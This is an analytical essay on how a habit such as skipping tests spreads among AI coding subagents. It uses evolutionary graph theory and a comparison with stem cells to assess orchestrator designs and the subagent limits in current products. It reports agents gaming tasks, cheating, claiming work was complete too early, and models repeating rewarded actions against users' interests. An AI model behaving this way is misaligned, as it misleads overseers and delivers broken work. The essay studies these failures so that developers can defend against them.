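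In this design, the guide's lines compete for limited space, but the agents don't compete. Suppose the guide holds 100 lines, and each new line replaces an old one at random. A given line has a 37% chance of surviving 100 additions. If it looks useful enough to be half as likely to be replaced each time, the chance is 61%. Brevity also helps, because a careful explanation takes up several lines.

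Several experiments confirm that remembered success can change later behaviour. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They also gave leading models of 2025 invented histories in which certain actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before, against the interests of users or the business. For example, a service agent offered refunds nobody had requested.

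*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains how a shortcut that worked under one set of conditions can become a general habit when an agent stores its highly rated runs and later retrieves the ones that resemble its current task. Bad entries can also last. In *SkillFlow* (2026), incorrect early skills kept lowering performance on later tasks. Both points concern the effects of stored text, and whether those effects cause one entry to displace another is a separate question.

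### Long-lived agents that keep creating workers

A long-lived orchestrator can spread a habit even if no worker creates subagents. In one of Cursor's designs, each worker sends its planner a handoff containing notes, concerns and deviations from the task, and the planner can then create more workers. If a worker reports in its handoff that the full tests time out, the planner may repeat this in every later brief.

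An orchestrator that runs for many waves has more chances to adopt the line. Suppose it has a 10% chance in each wave of adopting the line from a report, and never drops it. By the tenth wave, it has a 65% chance of having adopted the line. If each wave were run by a fresh orchestrator that had read none of the earlier reports, the chance for the tenth orchestrator would still be 10%.

The habit then spreads steadily instead of exponentially. A planner that creates ten workers per wave adds ten copies of the line each time, and the workers can't add more unless their reports influence another planner. A single planner has no rivals, but if several share a limited number of worker slots, the one that lasts longest or requests workers most often can outcompete the rest.

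However, drift in a long-lived agent doesn't always increase its number of workers. Lin describes a version of Cursor's system in which one continuous executor planned the work, created workers and merged their output. It began to sleep at random, do work itself, refuse to create more than a few narrow tasks, and claim too early that it had finished. Several of these behaviors would have left it with fewer workers. Lin attributes these problems to giving one agent too many roles.

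The table separates the derived routes from the nearest observations.

| Design | Derived route for test-skipping | Nearest observation |
|---|---|---|
| Nested spawning | Outbreeding, then outcompeting when slots run out | A change of wording affects how many tasks agents create |
| Rounds started from a winner | Outcompeting | Cheating programs outscore honest ones |
| Rewritable templates | Outbreeding as files and outcompeting for jobs | Skill libraries drift, and agents reuse flawed tools |
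| Shared memory | Lines outcompete other lines for space | Stored successes change later behaviour |
| Long-lived orchestrator | One agent repeats the line in every brief | A continuous executor drifted but often created fewer workers |

### Selection within runs and between runs

Selection among subagents can favour a habit that selection among whole setups removes, where a setup is the orchestrator's instructions, the templates and the harness settings. Suppose test-skipping takes over the migration and the converted program crashes. Subagents that skipped tests became more common in every wave, but the developers now abandon the whole setup. Tumour cells can similarly outbreed their neighbours and then die with the body.

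Cursor's developers have discarded several setups in this way. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an early design in which agents of equal rank coordinated through a shared file. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work went on for long periods without progress. The developers replaced this design with planners and workers. This is clearly selection between runs, but Lin doesn't report that cautious agents had more successors than bold ones within a run, so the agents may all have become cautious in response to the setup.

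The developers can also step in before a run ends. When Cursor's older system used Grok 4.5 to try to rebuild the database program SQLite, it made 68,000 commits (saved changes to the code) in two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before the developers paused it. The redesigned system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

To compare the two systems, the developers used a large test suite that the agents didn't know existed, and they read the code after each run to look for shortcuts. Under such a test, a setup gains nothing from reports that merely make the work sound finished. But with Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed the whole suite, although the old one needed 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one 9,908. The final score alone would have given developers no reason to prefer the new design.

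Users of AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs with a language model, make similar corrections. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) quotes one as saying that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Users frequently watched an exploratory run and then restarted with a modified version. This worked because they looked at what the programs did as well as their scores.

Developers are slow to correct bad setups between runs when failures are hard to see. Suppose half of a company's setups let test-skipping take over, and these fail visibly in 30% of runs, while the others do so in 10%. After each round of runs, the developers replace every failed setup with a copy of a successful one. The bad setups then take about nine rounds to fall from 50% to below 10%, whereas skipping can take over a run in one or two waves. If bad setups always failed visibly, one round would be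 enough to remove them.

Finding the cause can take longer still. Qi and colleagues note that one agent's error can pass through many others before anything visibly breaks, so tracing it by hand is impractical in large systems. Even a correct diagnosis rarely leads to a change in how the agents work together. Developers who can't tell where the skipping began may change the model or the number of workers but keep reusing notes the same way.

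The worst case is a company that judges whole runs the same way the orchestrator judged subagents. If it keeps the setups that finish soonest with clean reports, skipping tests is an advantage both within a run and between runs. Suppose the previous example's rates are reversed, so that developers keep 90% of the bad setups and 70% of the others. The bad setups then grow from 50% of the total to over 90% in nine rounds. The harm appears only when customers use the program, and by then the company may have used the same setup for many other jobs.

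Developers can also remove a check because it seems unnecessary. Cursor's system once had a separate judge that decided whether the work was complete. The developers dropped it to keep the system simple, because agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. After that change, the continuous executor claimed prematurely that work was complete, and the developers had to redesign the system again.

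Abandoning a setup removes a habit only if the text that carries it is deleted too. If the company rewrites the orchestrator's instructions but keeps the shared memory, the next run's agents will start by reading "full tests time out, check types only".

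## Which designs keep selection from getting a hold?

Deleting the text that carries a habit helps only after someone notices the habit. Developers can also set up a run so that a subagent's habits are unlikely to spread, mainly by controlling whose text new agents inherit. Evolutionary theory describes fairly precisely how much this matters, and the human body limits competition among its cells in a similar way.

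### The direction of copying

Evolutionary graph theory deals with populations in which each member can pass copies of itself only to certain others. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs*, introduced it by extending a standard model called the Moran process. In that model the population has a fixed size, N. At each step, one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a member picked at random. Eventually a new variant either dies out or takes over. If its fitness is r times that of the others, its chance of taking over is

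(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

Among ten agents, a variant with a 10% advantage takes over 14.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a variant with no advantage and 5.9% for one with a 10% disadvantage.

Many restrictions on copying don't change these figures. If the ten agents form a ring and each can pass its text only to the next one, the favoured variant still takes over 14.8% of the time. Lieberman and colleagues prove that the formula holds whenever copies land on every position at the same rate. Cutting the number of links between agents therefore doesn't by itself weaken selection.

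Having a single source of text weakens selection. Suppose a root sends text to nine subagents and receives none back. No copy ever replaces the root's text, so a variant that arises in the root is certain to take over, and one that arises in a subagent never can. If a variant is equally likely to arise in any of the ten agents, its chance of taking over is 10%, whether it spreads twice as well as the others or half as well. Lieberman and colleagues compare this to a company in which only the chief executive's ideas can prevail.

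An orchestrator has this structure if it writes every brief from its own fixed plan and its subagents' reports never change that plan. If reports can change the plan, a line from one subagent's report can end up in the briefs of all the others. This arrangement most resembles the theory's star, in which a centre exchanges copies with every outer member and the outer members have no direct links. Lieberman and colleagues found that a large star squares a variant's relative fitness, so a 10% advantage works like a 21% advantage.

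That result assumes that new variants are equally likely to arise anywhere. Adlam, Chatterjee and Nowak (2015), in *Amplifiers of selection*, examined variants that arise as copying errors instead. In a star of ten agents, the centre receives copies 81 times as often as any one outer agent, so nine in ten errors appear there. The next copy from an outer agent will probably overwrite them. The table applies the published formulas to ten agents.

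| Fitness relative to the others | Anyone can copy to anyone | One root, nothing flows back | Star, variants arise anywhere | Star, variants arise in copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 10% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1.1 | 14.8% | 10% | 18.2% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 65% | 19% |

In the migration, when a worker runs into slow tests and writes "check types only" in its notes, a variant arises at the edge of the star. With a 10% advantage, it has a 20% chance of taking over. When the orchestrator garbles a careful worker's report, the variant arises at the centre, and the same advantage gives it only a 2.4% chance. Opening the return path therefore matters most for habits that workers pick up on the job. These habits can't take over while the path is closed, but once it is open they have a better chance than if all ten agents copied freely from one another.

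Unlike the star's centre, a real orchestrator adds each new report to its context window and seldom replaces what was there, so its own mistakes may last much longer than the model suggests. Adlam and colleagues describe a modified star that is closer to this, in which most copies replace the member that made them and only a few reach anyone else. With ten members and a 10% advantage, their formulas give a variant a 19% chance of taking over if variants arise anywhere and 17% if they arise in copying, compared with 14.8% under free copying. So an orchestrator that usually keeps its own plan and only occasionally adopts a worker's approach may slow a habit's spread without weakening selection.

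A design can also suppress selection only partly. If planners read one another's notes and give instructions to workers that never send text back, selection can act among the planners but not among the workers. In one such structure that Adlam and colleagues list, a 10% advantage has the effect of a 4.8% advantage.

These percentages are better for comparing designs than for predicting the outcome of a run. The theory applies to one variant at a time in a population of constant size, with perfect copying and no time limit. An orchestrated run may end long before any variant takes over.

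### Stem cells

The lining of the human colon replaces itself at least once a week, which adds up to at least 3,000 times by the age of 60. Any cell that divided faster than its neighbours could spread, which is how cancers begin. Cairns argued in 1975 that animals must therefore have ways of "preventing free competition between cells" (recounted in Frank 2007, *Dynamics of Cancer*).

One such design is a hierarchy. Each crypt, or small pit, in a mouse's small intestine has four to six stem cells, which divide about once a day. Half of their daughter cells remain stem cells. The rest divide about six more times, move up to the surface, and fall off within about a week. Any mutation in these cells normally disappears with them. *Direct Measurements of Human Colon Crypt Stem Cell Niche Genetic Fidelity* estimates that stem cells make up only about 5% of a human crypt, so most copying errors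 happen in cells that leave no lasting descendants. The review *Cancer Evolution* describes a simple model in which a crypt is a line of N cells with a single stem cell at the bottom, so a lasting mutation can arise in only one of the N cells.

*A theory of evolutionary dynamics on any complex population structure* (Kuo, Nombela-Arrieta and Carja, 2024) uses a more general version of graph theory and also finds that the arrangement of stem cells suppresses selection.

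In Frank's account, a stem cell can produce 16 surface cells by dividing 16 times, or by dividing four times and leaving each daughter to divide into four. The second way gives the stem cell a quarter as many chances to mutate. Similarly, an orchestrator that briefs four subagents, each of which briefs four workers, reads four reports instead of 16 and has fewer chances to pick up a bad line. However, this adds a brief between the orchestrator and each worker, and every rewrite loses some fidelity.

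Cairns also suggested that a stem cell keeps the older strand of its DNA at each division and sends the newer one, which is more likely to contain errors, to the short-lived daughter cell. Frank cites several studies that support this. An orchestrator can do the equivalent by copying every brief from the original text, never from an earlier copy.

The comparison breaks down because a worker must return its results to be useful to the orchestrator, and it can return advice with them. A cell at the surface of the gut returns nothing to the stem cell, though cells in their first few divisions can still replace a stem cell that dies.

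### What each rule takes away

A design rule can stop selection by removing variation, inheritance or differences in reproduction. Some popular rules remove none of the three and only limit how far selection can go.

| Design rule | What it removes | How a habit can still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh briefs from a fixed original | Inheritance through briefs | Shared memory, edited project files, forks |
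| Read-only templates | Inheritance through templates, and competition between versions | Notes and briefs |
| Only the root can create agents | Differences in how many agents each subagent creates | The root reuses some subagents' notes more than others' |
| Equal quotas of successors | Differences in reproduction | Biased rewriting, or a habit that many agents pick up separately |
| Caps on depth and number | None, but fewer generations or smaller populations | New waves from the same root |
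| Ending agents after one task | Repeated reproduction by one long-lived agent | Whatever text outlasts the agent |

Fresh briefs are the most thorough of these rules, because they keep an agent's number of successors from affecting how common its behavior becomes. In a nested run, agents that skip the tests might still create three children for every two that careful agents create, but all the children would start from the same words. If 2% of agents start skipping tests unprompted, about 2% of each generation will skip them, however many children the skippers had.

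In May 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had an experimental feature of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a user could give Codex a spreadsheet and an instruction with blanks, and it would create one worker per row, filling in the blanks from that row. Each worker had to return exactly one result, in a fixed format if the user set one. For the migration, each row would name a directory, and the instruction to run the tests would reach every worker unchanged.

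A weaker version of the rule keeps only the most important lines constant. When Claude Code runs without a user present, a developer can have it add text to the end of every subagent's system prompt, including nested subagents. The line "Run the full tests before reporting" would then be copied with a fidelity of 1 to every subagent except forks, which reuse the conversation's own prompt. But the orchestrator could still write "full tests time out, check types only" in the brief, and the subagent would have to choose which instruction to follow.

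An engineer who wants templates to stay read-only would do better to protect the files themselves than to rely on taking away a subagent's writing and editing tools. Anthropic explains how to remove those tools, but a subagent that keeps the command line can usually change a file from there. Giving a subagent a persistent memory also switches the tools back on so that it can maintain its notes.

Letting only the root create agents works only when combined with a rule about notes. Subagents then can't create agents, so none can outbreed another in the ordinary sense. But in the migration, where the subagents sit directly below the root, the skippers still gain successors because the orchestrator reuses their notes.

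An equal quota gives every agent the same number of successors, which is stricter than setting a maximum. Under a maximum of five children, an agent whose line always creates five has 125 descendants in the third generation, while one whose line always creates two has eight. Under a quota of two, both have eight. The quota has to cover notes as well, so the orchestrator would draw equally on every subagent's notes, including those of subagents that failed. An equal quota also removes luck from who gets successors, which choosing notes at random would not do.

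If spawning depth is capped, a variant with a modest advantage has too few generations to become common. Capping the number of agents, however, as in the earlier example of nested spawning, doesn't slow the rise in the skippers' share.

Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, come close to single-use workers. Explore searches code and Plan gathers material for a plan. Both lack tools for writing and editing files, start without the project's instruction files, and can't be resumed once they finish. They can still influence later agents through their reports, but only if the agent that created them repeats what they wrote.

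### Limits in current products

Three widely used systems limit the creation of subagents by default, and users can change most of the settings.

| System | Layers below the root | Subagents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 running per session |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children per agent |
| Codex, May 2026 | 1 | 6 open |
| Codex, September 2026 | No setting listed | A default that OpenAI doesn't state |

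In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent at the deepest allowed layer doesn't receive the tool for creating agents. Setting the depth limit to one layer turns nesting off. Claude Code also caps the number of running subagents at 20, which Anthropic describes as a way to stop Claude from creating more while too many are running. The cap doesn't apply in a high-effort mode called ultracode, and resuming finished subagents can push the number past 20.

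OpenClaw limits how deeply subagents can be nested and how many children each agent can have, but because each agent has its own allowance of children, the two limits together would permit 3,905 subagents at once. The stated purpose of the cap on children is to prevent "runaway fan-out" from a single orchestrator. Users can lower the depth limit to one but can't raise it above five.

In May 2026, OpenAI gave the fullest reasons for limiting nesting. It advised users to keep Codex's limit of one layer unless they specifically needed more, because deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new subagents. That would use more tokens, take longer, strain the user's computer and make behaviour harder to predict.

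By September, OpenAI no longer listed a depth limit among Codex's settings, though Codex may still have one internally. In May, Codex created subagents only when a user explicitly asked. By September, it could also create them when a project's instruction file called for it, so an agent able to edit that file could affect how readily later agents create subagents.

These reasons all concern cost, speed and predictability, not inherited habits. In the migration, the limits do little to curb such habits, because the orchestrator can run repeated waves of ten subagents without reaching either of Claude Code's caps.

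### What suppression costs

A rule that stops bad habits from spreading usually stops good ones too. Suppose one subagent finds a setting that lets the slow tests finish in a minute. If the orchestrator copies every brief from a fixed original, the next wave's briefs won't mention the setting. If each subagent has a 10% chance of finding it alone, about nine in ten will work without it in every wave, and some of those may start skipping the tests because they are slow.

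Whether suppressing selection helps depends on the orchestrator's judgment. Fitness in evolutionary graph theory measures only how well something spreads by being copied, not how useful it is to the customer. If the orchestrator can tell good work from bad, the notes it copies most will tend to be the best ones, and suppressing selection wastes that knowledge. If it judges reports by how finished they sound, suppression protects the job from its mistakes. Reusing notes therefore makes sense when the orchestrator has a reliable test for the work, and fixed briefs are better when it can't check the results.

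Suppression also stops competition from removing variants that spread badly. *Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory* defines a suppressor as a structure in which, compared with a freely mixing population, beneficial variants take over less often and harmful ones more often. A variant that halves an agent's fitness takes over a freely mixing group of ten 0.1% of the time. In a group of ten with one root, it takes over 10% of the time, averaged over the agents it could arise in, because it is certain to take over if it arises in the root.

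Hindersin, Werner and colleagues (2016) raise the same difficulty for the body in *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* In small populations of cells, structures that suppress advantageous mutations typically let more harmful ones accumulate, and harmful mutations may be far more numerous. Whether suppression reduces overall cancer risk therefore depends on the balance between the two. For subagents, the balance is between habits that spread because they save time, such as skipping the tests, and faults that make notes less likely to be copied, such as confused instructions. No one seems to have measured how common each is.

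The most serious drawback is dependence on the root. If an orchestrator loses the instruction to run the tests when the harness summarizes its context window, every later brief may lack it, and there is no competing orchestrator to take over. Similarly, a colon crypt with a single stem cell would be extremely vulnerable to lethal mutations, according to *Direct Measurements of Human Colon Crypt Stem Cell Niche Genetic Fidelity*. If a crypt has several stem cells, a neighbour's descendants can replace one that dies, but this allows some competition within the crypt.

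The body contains that competition by keeping crypts apart. A mutant stem cell that divides faster may take over its own crypt but normally can't spread into the next, and the human colon has about ten million of them. An engineer could do something similar by dividing the migration equally among four orchestrators that never share notes. If each orchestrator has a 5% chance of drifting, giving the whole job to one carries a 5% chance of spoiling all of it. With four, the chance that at least one part goes wrong rises to 19%, but the chance that all four parts do is less than one in 100,000. These figures assume that the four drift independently, but four copies of one model with the same slow tests could easily all drift the same way.

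Frank also reports evidence that stem cells are unusually quick to die when radiation damages their DNA, which removes the mutation instead of risking a faulty repair. An engineer can likewise end a drifted orchestrator and start a new one from the original instructions. But the new orchestrator needs a list of finished directories, and if that list comes from the old one's notes, it may also inherit the habit that made the replacement necessary.

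A fixed form for reports and handovers could reduce both problems. It might have fields for the directory, the number of files converted, the test results and any settings that later agents need, but no space for general advice. The harness could fill in the test results from the command log. A useful setting would reach the next wave, while "check types only" would have no obvious place in the form. However, a setting that turns the slow tests off would fit as easily as one that speeds them up.
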